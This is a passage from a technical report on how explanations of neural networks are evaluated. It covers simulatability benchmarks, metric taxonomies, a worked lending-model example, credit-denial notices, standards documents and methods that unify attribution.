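| Language model with no access to tools | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Raw outputs of several explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Language model using the tools | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| The same, after a general review of its draft | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 |

FAX, Kim and colleagues' method, splits a draft explanation into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the player. To test a claim that the player is trying to get iron, for example, FAX can remove the iron from the state and see whether the action changes. It then deletes or rewrites the claims that fail. A language model rated the explanations equally informative with and without these tests, so readers could hardly have told from the text which ones had been tested.

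The comparison somewhat favours FAX, because FAX checks its claims by editing states and running the player, which is also how the benchmark scores them. The benchmark also tests each explanation on its own predictions, so an explanation that claims less can face easier tests than one that claims more. It therefore cannot include a group without explanations, and 0.46 is an accuracy, not a gain over predicting without an explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a fixed set of states for all explanations, and acknowledge that they did not test the explanations or the benchmark with people.

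Their results on ordinary tables of data support the findings about class names. On three well-known datasets, the language model that had no tools and could not examine the classifier got the best score for the original classifiers, 0.74, where chance is 0.5. It could rely on general knowledge, for example that people with more previous offences are more likely to reoffend. When the team removed the number of previous offences from the criminal records and retrained the classifier, the language model's score on that dataset fell from 0.78 to 0.54.

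### Whether usefulness is the right common measure

Hong and Roth argue that simulatability allows different kinds of explanation to be compared, because any of them can be tested by whether it helps someone anticipate what the model will do. Colin and colleagues similarly hold that people understand a model's rules if they can use them to predict its outputs. The argument is strong because simulatability can be tested without agreeing on a correct explanation or converting rules into heatmaps. The test also penalises both explanations that are faithful but unreadable and those that are clear but wrong.

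The test also catches persuasive but false explanations fairly well, because they should lower people's accuracy even if people would rate them highly. However, the average change in accuracy can hide the errors an explanation causes. If an explanation corrects ten predictions and spoils eight, the average shows a small gain, and researchers may not report the eight. They can reduce this risk by publishing both counts, along with how confident people were when they were wrong.

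Differences between readers are harder to deal with. In the lending example, the same maps led to four or five correct predictions depending on how someone interpreted the numbers. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with explanations that helped three other models, and Colin and colleagues warn that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert. A simulatability score therefore measures how well an explanation works for a particular type of reader. A bank that plans to give explanations to customers learns little from testing them on computer science students, and may learn even less from testing them on GPT-5-mini.

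An explanation can also improve predictions without describing the network. For example, Llama's reasoning helped GPT-5-mini predict other models. A researcher can check for this by giving some readers an explanation from a different network. If it helps them as much as the network's own explanation, the benefit comes from information about the task. This control takes little work and would make high scores for written reasons much easier to interpret.

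Finally, rankings can change with the task. Step-by-step reasoning was far better than reasons written afterwards in Hong and Roth's test on Wikipedia passages, but slightly worse in their test on yes/no questions. The ranking can also change in the lending example. Over all five remaining applicants, the two misleading rules led to two correct predictions, and the maps led to four for a reader who thought any positive number was enough. If the bank tests only the two applicants who have an account, the rules lead to two correct predictions and the maps to one. The rules now look better than the maps, even though the explanations and the readers are the same.

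## Whether one benchmark could serve every kind of explanation

Simulatability can put rules, maps and sentences on one scale, but the ranking can change with the reader and the task. Other common scales have different problems. The argument against a single benchmark for every kind of explanation has four premises:

1. To rank explanations of every kind, a benchmark needs one quantity that researchers can measure for all of them.
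2. Different kinds of explanation make different claims about a network, so a direct test of one claim does not apply to the others.
3. Researchers can translate every explanation into one form, but the choice of form favours some claims over others.
4. They can instead measure how much each explanation helps someone, but the result depends on who uses it and for what.

If all four premises are true, no single benchmark can produce a ranking that holds for every kind of explanation and every purpose. Each premise has a serious objection, and some of these objections allow for more limited common tests.

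### Few metrics cover every kind

The review by Dembinsky and colleagues shows that the field is far from having a common measure of quality. They read 866 papers in full, kept the 362 that proposed a new metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. For each group, they recorded which kinds of explanation researchers had already applied it to, and which others it seemed adaptable to, though they knew of no published case.

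| Kind of explanation | Groups with direct support | Groups with direct or merely possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Salience maps and other feature attributions | 25 | 25 |
| Examples, including counterfactuals | 15 | 25 |
| Proxy models and rules | 11 | 21 |
| Concepts | 6 | 22 |
| Written explanations | 2 | 17 |

The first column shows what researchers have done, and the second adds what the reviewers judged they could do. Only the first is evidence that a metric works for a kind of explanation. The reviewers' search ended in January 2025 and excluded tests with people, so the table leaves out simulatability studies with human readers. It counts groups of metrics rather than papers, and a group can rest on one paper or on more than a hundred.

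Even counting possible uses, only 15 of the 41 groups could fit all five kinds of explanation, while 19 fit just one. Most of the 15 measure qualities such as an explanation's size, running time or stability. Only three, a significance check and two randomisation tests, mainly measure whether an explanation is accurate about the network, and the randomisation tests can only rule methods out.

The better-established measures of faithfulness are more specialised. Tests that alter the important parts of an input, which come from 75 papers, apply to salience maps and concepts. Tests of whether outputs agree, from 34 papers, apply only to proxy models and rules.

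A benchmark might work by combining several measures into one score. Dembinsky and colleagues describe proposals to rescale scores, for example by comparing them with those of a random and a perfect explanation, and then take a weighted sum or a harmonic mean. They found no consensus on how to do this. The ranking can also depend on the weights. In the lending model, the rule "approve if a or b" matches 100% of decisions and has an R² of 0.63, while the best straight line matches 62.5% and has an R² of 0.79. The rule scores higher if the two measures count equally, but the line scores higher if R² has more than about 70% of the weight.

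Another approach avoids weights. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* describes a system that collects counterfactuals from several methods and discards any counterfactual if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This works well when some counterfactuals are clearly worse than others. In the lending model, the system would keep both the rule and the line, because each is better on one measure. It could not include a salience map, because the map has neither score.

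A single benchmark therefore does need a common quantity, but that does not show that no such quantity exists. Two candidates are simulatability and how accurately Cardozo and colleagues' classifier recognised faulty networks from their explanations. The case against a single benchmark depends on whether such a quantity can be fair to every kind of explanation.

### Different claims about the same network

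The rule "approve if a or b" predicts the model's decision for every applicant. For the applicant who has a salary, a guarantor and an account (a = b = c = 1), the occlusion map (0, 0, 0.4) gives the fall in the score when each feature is removed on its own. The label "has some assured means of repayment" describes what a unit inside the network represents. All three explanations are correct, but we learn little about the others by testing one. For example, counting how often the rule matches the model's decisions cannot show whether the label is right.

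A March 2025 draft specification on explainability from two international standards bodies, ISO/IEC (2025), allows for such differences. It defines a "rationale" as the information on which a system bases its decisions, and a "justification" as information that is sufficient for choosing a decision, whether or not the system used it. An explanation can express either. Suppose a bank's policy is to approve anyone with a salary or a guarantor, but its network looks only at salaries. For an applicant with both, "the applicant has a guarantor" justifies the approval but is not the network's rationale. A faithfulness test should fail this sentence if it is offered as a rationale, but not if it is offered only as a justification.

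Philosophers have also proposed several accounts of what an explanation is. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, illustrate the differences with a rainbow. One explanation derives it from the laws of optics and the state of the atmosphere, and another follows sunlight as it enters the raindrops and bends. Schuster and Boge conclude that a phenomenon can have several acceptable explanations, and that which one is preferable depends on context.

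Explanations of the same kind can also make different claims, which is a difficulty for this premise. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, give the example of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If a feature has a value of 5 and a weight of 0.4, a gradient map gives it 0.4, the change in output per unit of the feature. A map of contributions gives it 2, the amount it adds to the output. Both are correct, but a test that requires the importances to add up to the output would fail the gradient map, which isn't meant to divide up the output. If different claims ruled out comparison, even a benchmark for salience maps alone would be impossible.

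Different kinds of explanation can also make the same claim. For example, a proxy model and a set of rules can both be offered as ways to predict the network's decisions, and fidelity compares them fairly on that. This objection is a good reason not to have a separate benchmark for each kind, but it does not justify a single benchmark for all of them. It suggests dividing benchmarks by claim. One could test predictions of decisions and another predictions of what happens when features are removed, and each could accept any kind of explanation that makes the claim being tested.

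### The case for shared consistency tests

Schuster and Boge accept that explanations have different purposes, but still propose criteria for all methods. Their main test, explanation method robustness, compares a method with itself. The method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different cases. If z₁ and z₂ are two cases (each an input with the network's output), X(z) is the explanation of a case, and d′ and d measure distances between cases and between explanations, the test requires

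d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ whenever d′(z₁, z₂) < ε

d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′ whenever d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′

The thresholds δ, ε, δ′ and ε′ depend on the context. Since different cases should sometimes get the same explanation, Schuster and Boge also allow a weaker version of the second condition that permits rare exceptions.

Methods that pass can then take a test of explanatory robustness, which compares them with one another. Two methods with the same goal should agree about the same case:

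d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε

Here X̂ is the second method and φ translates its output into the form of the first. The methods' outputs should also differ when they explain clearly different cases, since outputs that always match may not depend on the network.

These tests work even when nobody knows the correct explanation. They also compare maps with maps and rules with rules, so nobody has to translate one kind of explanation into another. Schuster and Boge cite studies in which salience methods failed such tests. In one, adding a constant to the input data changed several kinds of salience map, although the network's predictions stayed the same. In another, the maps for two very different predictions were nearly identical. Different kinds of explanation can also share these tests more easily than most. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, researchers have already used one of them, which checks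 whether similar inputs get similar explanations, on salience maps, examples, proxy models and written explanations. Those are all the kinds in their table except concepts.

But a common test does not automatically give a common ranking, because the formulas do not specify how large a change in a decision tree is equivalent to a change of 0.1 in a salience map. Someone has to decide that, so it is easier to use the tests to pass or fail each method than to rank the methods.

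They can also fail a correct explanation. If the applicant with all three features loses the guarantor, the model's score stays at 1.0 and the decision stays the same. The occlusion map changes from (0, 0, 0.4) to (0.6, 0, 0.4), because the model would now decline the applicant without the salary. The change is large but accurate, and a smoother map would hide the model's new reliance on the salary.

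When we compare methods, their explanations may again make different claims. If we write the rule as (1, 1, 0), with a 1 for each feature it names, it disagrees with the occlusion map (0, 0, 0.4) about which features matter. Both are correct, because the rule describes decisions and the map describes scores. Disagreement suggests an error only when the explanations make the same claim, which is why Schuster and Boge require a shared goal. They also acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee correctness, and that researchers have not yet measured how closely the two are related. The tests are most useful for excluding unreliable methods before a more specific comparison.

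### How translation reverses the line and the rule

Suppose a benchmark converts every explanation into importance scores and compares them with the effect of removing one feature at a time. For the applicant with a = b = c = 1, the best straight line's scores are its coefficients, (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and the rule's scores are (1, 1, 0).

| | Salary (a) | Guarantor (b) | Account (c) | Correlation with the first row |
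|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the model's score when the feature is removed | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | |
| Line | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | +1 |
| Rule | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The line gets the best possible result and the rule the worst, even though the rule copies all eight of the model's decisions and the line only five. The line does well because it gives the account slightly more importance than the other two features. Correlation doesn't depend on the size of that difference, so the scores (0.3, 0.3, 0.301) would also get +1.

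The result reverses if the benchmark removes two features at a time and adds up their importances.

| Features removed | Fall in the model's score | Line's total | Rule's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 |
| a and c | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| b and c | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |

The rule's correlation is now +1 and the line's is −1. The model, the applicant and both explanations are the same as before.

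Translating in the other direction causes a similar problem. The occlusion map (0, 0, 0.4) matches the single-feature test perfectly. If a benchmark requires rules, the natural translation of this map is "approve if the applicant has an account", because the other features have zero importance. That rule matches four of the eight decisions, which is no better than chance. The translation has turned a description of one applicant's decision into a rule for all applicants.

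A less crude translation of the rule into importances would not make it agree with single-feature deletion. Either feature is enough by itself, so the two could split the credit as (0.5, 0.5, 0), but the correlation would still be −1. Another option is to remove features from the rule one at a time and see whether its decision changes. It never does for this applicant, so all three importances are 0 and the correlation is undefined. No reasonable translation can give the account the most importance, because the rule does not use the account. The rule omits it because it never changes a decision.

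Researchers would do better to publish several translations and check whether the ranking stays the same. FunnyBirds makes this possible because its interface functions define exactly how each explanation becomes a list of parts. If one method scores highest under every reasonable translation, the choice of translation matters little. The lending model's correlations are extreme because it has only three features, and rankings for real networks may be more stable. But researchers need to show this for each benchmark.

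Translation also affects tests with people. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* reports an online survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations for a network's classifications of animal photographs. The explanations came from RISE, ProtoPNet and ACE, which looks for concepts in the data. The methods' different graphical styles had confused people in a pilot study, so Zofia Frackowiak, who ran the project for a master's thesis, redrew all the explanations in one style with a coloured outline. ProtoPNet received 1,045 points, ACE 763 and RISE 643.

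Redrawing the explanations as outlines removed differences in colour scheme, which could have affected people's preferences but had nothing to do with the quality of the methods. But ProtoPNet explains a decision by matching part of the image to a stored example, and an outline alone does not show that example. The survey therefore compared how much people liked the marked regions, which is a narrower question than which explanation was best.

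### Scores that depend on the user and the task

Measuring how useful explanations are avoids the need to translate them, because people can use a rule or a map as it is. However, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in a draft report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), state that no explanation suits everyone and that different users need different types.

The animal survey gives some support for this, although it measured preference rather than usefulness. Respondents preferred ProtoPNet most clearly for zebras, pandas and tigers, but they preferred ACE for bison and were almost evenly split on elephants. People with experience of explanation methods had a stronger preference for ProtoPNet, while people without that experience preferred ACE. The overall result therefore depends partly on which animals and people were in the survey, and it might have been closer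 with more bison and fewer specialists.

This dependence on users and tasks is a well-supported concern, but it does not prove that a common benchmark is impossible. If rankings change in only a few cases and stay similar across most users and tasks, an average would be a fair summary. Klein and colleagues found that rankings of salience methods usually carried over between datasets with the same type of input. Researchers do not yet have data on whether usefulness is equally stable across different kinds of explanation, but they could collect them with the grid of methods and real tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed.

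Researchers can also compare every kind of explanation for one type of user and one task. A test of whether loan officers can predict a network's decisions would give a valid ranking for loan officers who need to make such predictions. The argument is therefore strong against a universal ranking but much weaker against a shared benchmark for one purpose.

### Whether separate communities are to blame

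A rival view is that researchers' habits are to blame. Wang and Wang argue that researchers introduce many metrics as "by-products" of new explanation methods, to show the advantages of their own work. Schuster and Boge quote a harsher critic, who writes that benchmarks used in this way "become advertisement space rather than an objective standard". Dembinsky and colleagues also found that metrics usually appear in papers about a new method and that the field has no unified vocabulary, so keyword searches worked poorly and the team had to trace references from paper to paper.

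A good counterfactual should change the input very little and describe a realistic case. Many methods build these criteria into their search for counterfactuals. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that it is circular for papers to then use the same criteria to compare the results with those of earlier methods.

Wang and Wang's experiments also show that widely used metrics can be badly misleading. They first tested the pointing game on a linear model that recognised handwritten digits, so each pixel's true contribution was known. They then changed the top left pixel's weights by the same amount for every digit, so that it contributed more than any other pixel. The model gave the same answers as before, with an accuracy of 79.51%, and the explanation was still exactly right. But the pointing game score fell from 100% to 0%, because the highest point was now in the corner. In another experiment,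 removing random pixels from photographs lowered a network's performance faster than removing the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. Wang and Wang conclude that the metric is not a reliable way to decide which explanation is better, rather than that random maps are better explanations.

If habits were the whole problem, researchers could solve it by working together and adapting each other's metrics. By the review's counts, this could increase the groups of metrics for written explanations from two to 17, and for concepts from six to 22. Dembinsky and colleagues call the current separation a missed opportunity.

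But the line and the rule swap rankings even in a model where nobody is promoting a method and anyone can check the arithmetic, so better cooperation would not change that result. Some gaps also have a technical cause. Dembinsky and colleagues found no group of known-answer tests for proxy models, probably because several proxies can copy a network equally well, so no single one is correct. Guidotti's known rules partly fill this gap, but only for artificial classifiers. Researchers' habits explain much of the shortage of shared metrics, but some metrics would still disagree after everyone had adopted them, because explanations make different claims.

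### Standard reports for metrics

Researchers could standardise how they report metrics without agreeing on which to use. In May 2026, Gipiškis and Kurasova proposed the XAI Evaluation Card, a form to accompany any study that introduces a new metric. They modelled it on model cards, which document what a machine learning model does and for whom. The card addresses five problems that they found across eleven surveys:

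- Papers introduce metrics without naming the property they measure.
- They report results without stating the conditions in which the results are valid.
- Few test how sensitive a new metric is to its settings.
- Few acknowledge or interpret disagreements between metrics.
- Many provide no working code.

A card for the single-feature deletion test of the lending model could contain these entries:

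| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target property | faithfulness to the model's score |
| Level of evaluation | no people involved |
| Assumptions | each feature affects the score separately |
| Gaming risk | a method can give the account all the importance and get a perfect result |
| Known failure cases | features that can replace each other, such as the salary and the guarantor |
| Handling disagreement | prefer the share of matched decisions if the user wants to predict approvals |

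A reader of this card would know not to use the test to compare the line with the rule, but could still do so. Gipiškis and Kurasova call the card "non-prescriptive", meaning it requires no particular metric, level of evaluation or validation procedure. Authors can also mark a field as not applicable if they give a reason.

Their own completed example of the card, for the area under the deletion curve, contains useful guidance. They warn that a method could score well by choosing pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, and they recommend prioritizing the deletion area over the insertion area when a safety auditor needs to know which features are necessary. But they treat a high deletion area as good, whereas researchers normally want a low one. The template has no field for the formula or for whether high or low values are better, so a reader could not resolve the confusion from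 the card alone.

The card also does not cover studies that pick whichever existing metric makes their results look best. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest that reviewers check for cards, first at workshops and later at larger conferences. Reviewers could address selective reporting at the same time by asking authors which other metrics they tried.

### A test for one use: credit-denial notices

A legal requirement can narrow the choice of metric much further. When a lender in the United States denies credit, it must send the applicant a notice stating the "principal reasons" for the denial. Shanklin and colleagues use these notices to examine how far a real setting can determine what counts as a faithful explanation.

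Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the requirement, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to describe how each factor counted against the applicant, and the rules do not require a particular method for selecting reasons. The interpretation accepts, for example, naming the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The notices are mainly meant to discourage discrimination, by making lenders state the basis of their decisions, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications.

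Shanklin and colleagues apply this to a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference between their scores among the factors. Each factor's share is the average effect of changing it, taken over every order in which the factors could change. This is a version of the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing up a joint result. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, the procedure ranks notices in the same order as a variant of faithfulness correlation. The bank's method for producing explanations therefore already contains a metric.

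They argue that the setting justifies comparing a declined applicant with someone who only just qualified. The notice explains why the lender declined the applicant instead of approving them, and one of the official examples uses people near the passing score. The applicant also learns more from this comparison. The Wells Fargo procedure allows it, but its published illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each factor.

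In the lending model, the choice of reference can determine whether acting on the stated reason would lead to approval. Suppose the model declines an applicant who has none of the three features, and the notice has room for one reason. If the reference has all three features, the procedure assigns 0.4 to the account and 0.3 each to the salary and the guarantor, so the notice gives the missing account as the reason. An applicant who then opened an account would score 0.4 and be declined again. If the reference has only a salary, which gives a score of 0.6, the procedure assigns the whole difference to the salary. The notice then gives the missing salary as the reason, and getting one would lead to approval. A reference with only a guarantor would work equally well, but the reason would be the missing guarantor, so using a reference near the cut-off still leaves a choice of which reason to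 give.

The setting does not determine how to treat factors that work together. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit enquiries by 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally between the two joint factors, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either joint factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the credit-use figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

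Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve that case but fail where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that there are legal reasons on both sides and that the law does not settle the question. They leave to future work which model responses should count in a notice's favour and how to combine them.

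Their analysis covers salience maps and sets of named features, but the same idea could support a benchmark for other kinds of explanation. The law already requires the output to be a short list of reasons, so researchers would not have to invent a common form. A rule could be converted into a list of the conditions that the applicant failed to meet, and a counterfactual into a list of the changes that would lead to approval. For the applicant with none of the features, the rule "approve if a or b" gives the reasons "no regular salary and no guarantor". The benchmark would fix the reference and the number of reasons, then test each list against the model. Its results would apply only to credit notices and would not show which method is best for an engineer looking for a fault.

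### Whether official standards prescribe a metric

Official documents on explainability mostly set out principles, definitions and guidance. NIST (2021) lists four principles for explainable systems. One, "explanation accuracy", requires explanations to reflect correctly how the system produced its output. This is close to faithfulness as this report uses the term, but NIST states it as a principle rather than a formula.

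ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in September 2025, is more detailed. It includes a clause on evaluating explanations, but its stated purpose is to describe methods and give guidance on when they apply, and it calls its taxonomy "non-exhaustive". The ISO/IEC draft defines two terms that correspond to familiar measures. "Behavioural accuracy", which resembles fidelity, is how well the outcomes suggested by an explanation match the system's actual decisions. "Simulatability" is people's ability to work out the output by applying the given criteria in their heads. Neither definition includes a formula or a passing score, and the draft states that the right approach depends on the context and the people involved.

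The transparency standard P7001, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), includes only a few requirements for explanations, such as answering "why?" and "what if?" questions. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes P7001 as too brief on explainability and therefore proposes a separate scoresheet. IEEE's *Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, approved in February 2024, comes closer to prescribing metrics. It is meant to provide "measurable solutions" for evaluating the accuracy, privacy and security of explainable systems. But it is only a guide, and those criteria do not include simulatability or usefulness to a particular reader.

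The working group for IEEE's *P2976 XAI* has the more ambitious aim of defining the requirements a system must meet to count as partially or fully explainable. In July 2024, a public database of AI standards still listed the group's document, IEEE's *Standard for XAI*, as a pre-draft.

European rules are also general. An analysis cited by *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) found the explainability provisions of the EU's AI Act so abstract that it is hard to define specific metrics from them. European standards bodies are working on more detailed documents, including CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The framework's draft part on transparency has requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector, but its published scope includes no metric for explanations.

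Regulation B specifies what a credit notice must contain but does not prescribe a metric. Its official interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons the notice gives. These details give a test designer much more to work with than a general duty to be transparent, but only for credit decisions.

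## Research that combines kinds of explanation

A lender could show a loan officer both a rule and a salience map. Gilpin and colleagues called in 2018 for research that joins explanations across categories, and work on combining kinds takes four forms. Researchers show that different methods share the same mathematics, express one kind of explanation in terms taken from another, build explanations into training, or use one explanation to check another. A combination is useful if it shows something that neither part shows alone. But an error in one part can pass to the other, and if two explanations share an error, their agreement can make it look well supported.

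### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight methods, including LIME and several salience methods, solve the same kind of problem. Each looks for a simple model g that imitates the network f near an input x₀:

g* = the g in G with the lowest average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over alterations ξ from Z

G is a family of simple models, here linear ones. Z is the neighbourhood, a random procedure for altering the input, and ξ is one alteration. The loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f on the altered input, by comparing either their outputs (squared error) or their slopes (gradient matching). The weights of the best g are the explanation.

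| Method | How it alters the input | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME (a LIME variant for continuous features) | adds random noise | squared error |
| SmoothGrad | adds random noise | gradient matching |
| Plain gradient | adds noise that shrinks towards zero | gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | multiplies the whole input by a number between 0 and 1 | gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | multiplies the whole input by a number very close to 1 | gradient matching |
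| LIME | switches random features off, with more weight on nearby inputs | squared error |
| KernelSHAP | switches random features off, with weights that produce Shapley values | squared error |
| Occlusion | singles out one feature at a time | squared error |

The lending model shows how two methods can both be correct but produce different maps because they use different neighbourhoods. For the applicant who has a salary (a), a guarantor (b) and an account (c), the salary's slope is 0.6 over half of the range that Integrated Gradients covers and 0 over the other half. A line with weight w for the salary therefore has an average loss of ½(0.6 − w)² + ½w², which is smallest when w is 0.3. The plain gradient considers only tiny changes to the applicant, where the slope is 0, so its best weight is 0.

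Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the error that even the best simple model makes on its worst input. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in some other neighbourhood. If we measure error as the gap between the line's score and the lending model's, d is 0.15 for straight lines. A line with the plain gradient's weights, 0.6 + 0.4c, gives the right score for six of the eight applicants but is wrong by 0.6 for the two who have neither a salary nor a guarantor.

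Their experiments show the same dependence in trained networks. On a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, seven of the methods fell into two groups, with similar explanations within each group. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient formed one group, and LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input formed the other. The team then explained 100 predictions and altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should hardly change the output if the ranking is good. Which group did better depended on how the team altered those features. The group of five did better when the team replaced them with zero, and the group of two did better when the team added noise.

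With this common account, someone who has two conflicting maps can tell whether the conflict comes from different neighbourhoods or from a mistake. The account can also help in choosing a method. Han and colleagues recommend that when the network is a linear model, the explanation should return its weights. On continuous data, methods that add noise do this, but Integrated Gradients and LIME return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. However, the account leaves out Grad-CAM, and all eight methods it covers belong to the 2018 survey's processing category. It therefore unites proxy models with salience maps but doesn't connect that category to the survey's others.

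### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME with equal weights all give (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) for the applicant with all three features. Their agreement does not mean that losing the salary would lower this applicant's score by 0.3. Removing a salary lowers the lending model's score by 0.6 for applicants without a guarantor and by 0 for those with one. All three methods split the joint effect of the salary and the guarantor because they use a linear model. Occlusion and the plain gradient also agree, both giving (0, 0, 0.4), but neither shows that the model relies on the applicant having at least one of the two.

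How much a second explanation adds depends on whether its mistakes are independent of the first's. Suppose 10% of a hospital's networks rely on a tag in the corner of an X-ray, and a salience method marks the tag in 90% of those networks and in 30% of the others. If the method marks the tag in a network, the probability that the network relies on it rises from 10% to 25%. If an equally accurate method that makes its mistakes independently also marks the tag, the probability rises to 50%. If the second method always produces the same map as the first, the probability stays at 25%.

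*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several cases in which methods produce the same results in different ways. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, approaches Integrated Gradients when the steps between the two inputs are small. A common form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) equals gradient × input on certain simple networks. But explanations often disagree in practice. The same survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Agreement between methods is evidence for a claim when they could easily have disagreed if the claim were false.

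Even very different local methods share one limitation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that, with only weak assumptions about a network, a user learns nothing about it from a common method's explanation at one input. For instance, the gradient (0, 0, 0.4) fits the lending model but also fits a model that ignores salaries and guarantors. Explanations become informative if the user can assume that the network is simple or that its output changes slowly. A second local explanation at the same input does not justify either assumption.

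### Attribution to inputs, training data and components

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea beyond inputs. Researchers also attribute a network's output to its training examples and to its internal components, such as single units or whole layers. These three lines of work developed in separate communities, but they use the same techniques.

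| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Internal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change something and observe the output | occlusion | retrain without one example | causal tracing |
| Average over many combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use slopes | plain gradient | influence functions | attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Causal tracing runs the network three times. In the lending network, one internal unit h outputs 1 for anyone with a salary or a guarantor. The clean run uses the applicant with all three features, so h is 1 and the score is 1.0. The corrupted run removes the salary and the guarantor, which changes h to 0 and the score to 0.4. The last run keeps the corrupted input but sets h back to 1, which recovers the whole loss of 0.6 and returns the score to 1.0.

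Combining this result with the occlusion map (0, 0, 0.4) shows that the salary and the guarantor can each replace the other, which neither method shows alone. The map by itself suggests that neither feature matters. Tracing shows that they matter together, through h, but not whether one of them would have been enough. Combining the methods can also carry a mistake from one to the other. If a researcher assumes from the map that only single features matter, and so removes only the salary in the corrupted run, h stays at 1 and the score does not fall. Tracing would then wrongly give h no credit.

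Zhang and colleagues describe a similar example: attribution to inputs may show no reliance on a sensitive feature, while attribution to components reveals units that encode a biased pattern. The evidence in their position paper is mainly the list of parallel methods, and the most concrete proposals come from gaps in that list. For example, researchers use second-order slopes, which measure how slopes change, for inputs and training examples but could also try them for components. Zhang and colleagues also hypothesize that Han's account of local approximation might extend to all three types of attribution.

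### Objections to unification

Zhang and colleagues discuss the objection that the fields have done well separately and should stay separate. Each has its own useful comparisons. For example, researchers can compare training-data attribution with other ways of choosing a small, representative dataset, and component attribution with methods that remove unneeded parts of a network. Zhang and colleagues reply that a shared view can still inspire new methods. This is a reasonable defence of sharing ideas, but it gives less reason to share a benchmark.

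Others might prefer a different classification, and Zhang and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders, non-linear proxies and some methods based on simulation fall outside theirs. They respond that it covers most of the representative methods. They also consider Saphra and Wiegreffe's argument that communities attach different meanings to the same terms. Zhang and colleagues see this argument as compatible with their position because it treats the differences as historical and cultural, rather than as signs of strictly independent methods.

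Unification is still limited because scores calculated in the same way can mean different things. A score of 0.4 for a training example predicts the effect of retraining the network without it, while a score of 0.4 for a unit predicts the effect of switching that unit off. Methods that share a technique also share its weaknesses. Leaving out one of two nearly identical loan records may hardly change the retrained network, just as removing the salary changes nothing for an applicant with a guarantor. This form of unification also leaves out rules and written reasons, because they are not lists of scores.

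### Rules written over visual concepts

A rule about named concepts can be short, whereas one about millions of pixels would be unreadable. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called FLUENT that combines rules with named concepts. For bees, an expert's rule might be "green head and thorax, pollen on the hind legs, no fuzzy body, no dense hair on the hind legs".

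FLUENT first trains one classifier for the type of bee and another for each concept, all on features from an existing image network. It measures how often each classifier makes mistakes on labelled images. For a new photograph, it gives every expert rule r a weight:

w(r) = P(predicted label | class of r) × Σ Π P(predicted concept | true concept)·P(true concept)

The sum covers every combination of true concepts that satisfies the rule, and the product covers the concepts that the rule mentions. FLUENT selects the rule with the largest share of the total weight. To illustrate a concept that the rule requires, FLUENT blacks out patches of the photograph and highlights the patch whose removal lowers the concept's score most. To illustrate a concept that must be absent, it highlights the concept in a similar photograph that contains it.

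Suppose there are only two equally common groups of bees, one fuzzy and one not fuzzy. The label classifier is right 60% of the time and answers "fuzzy group", while the concept classifier is right 90% of the time and answers "not fuzzy". The rule for the fuzzy group gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03, and the rule for the other group gets 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18. FLUENT would choose the rule for the other group, which has 86% of the total weight, so it would explain the answer "fuzzy group" with a rule for a different group.

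Mirhaji and colleagues tested 12 image networks on 300 synthetic images and 600 photographs of bees. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Images and network | Label classifier correct | Concept classifiers correct | Label implied by the rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, ResNet-50 | 39.0 | 79.9 | 85.3 |
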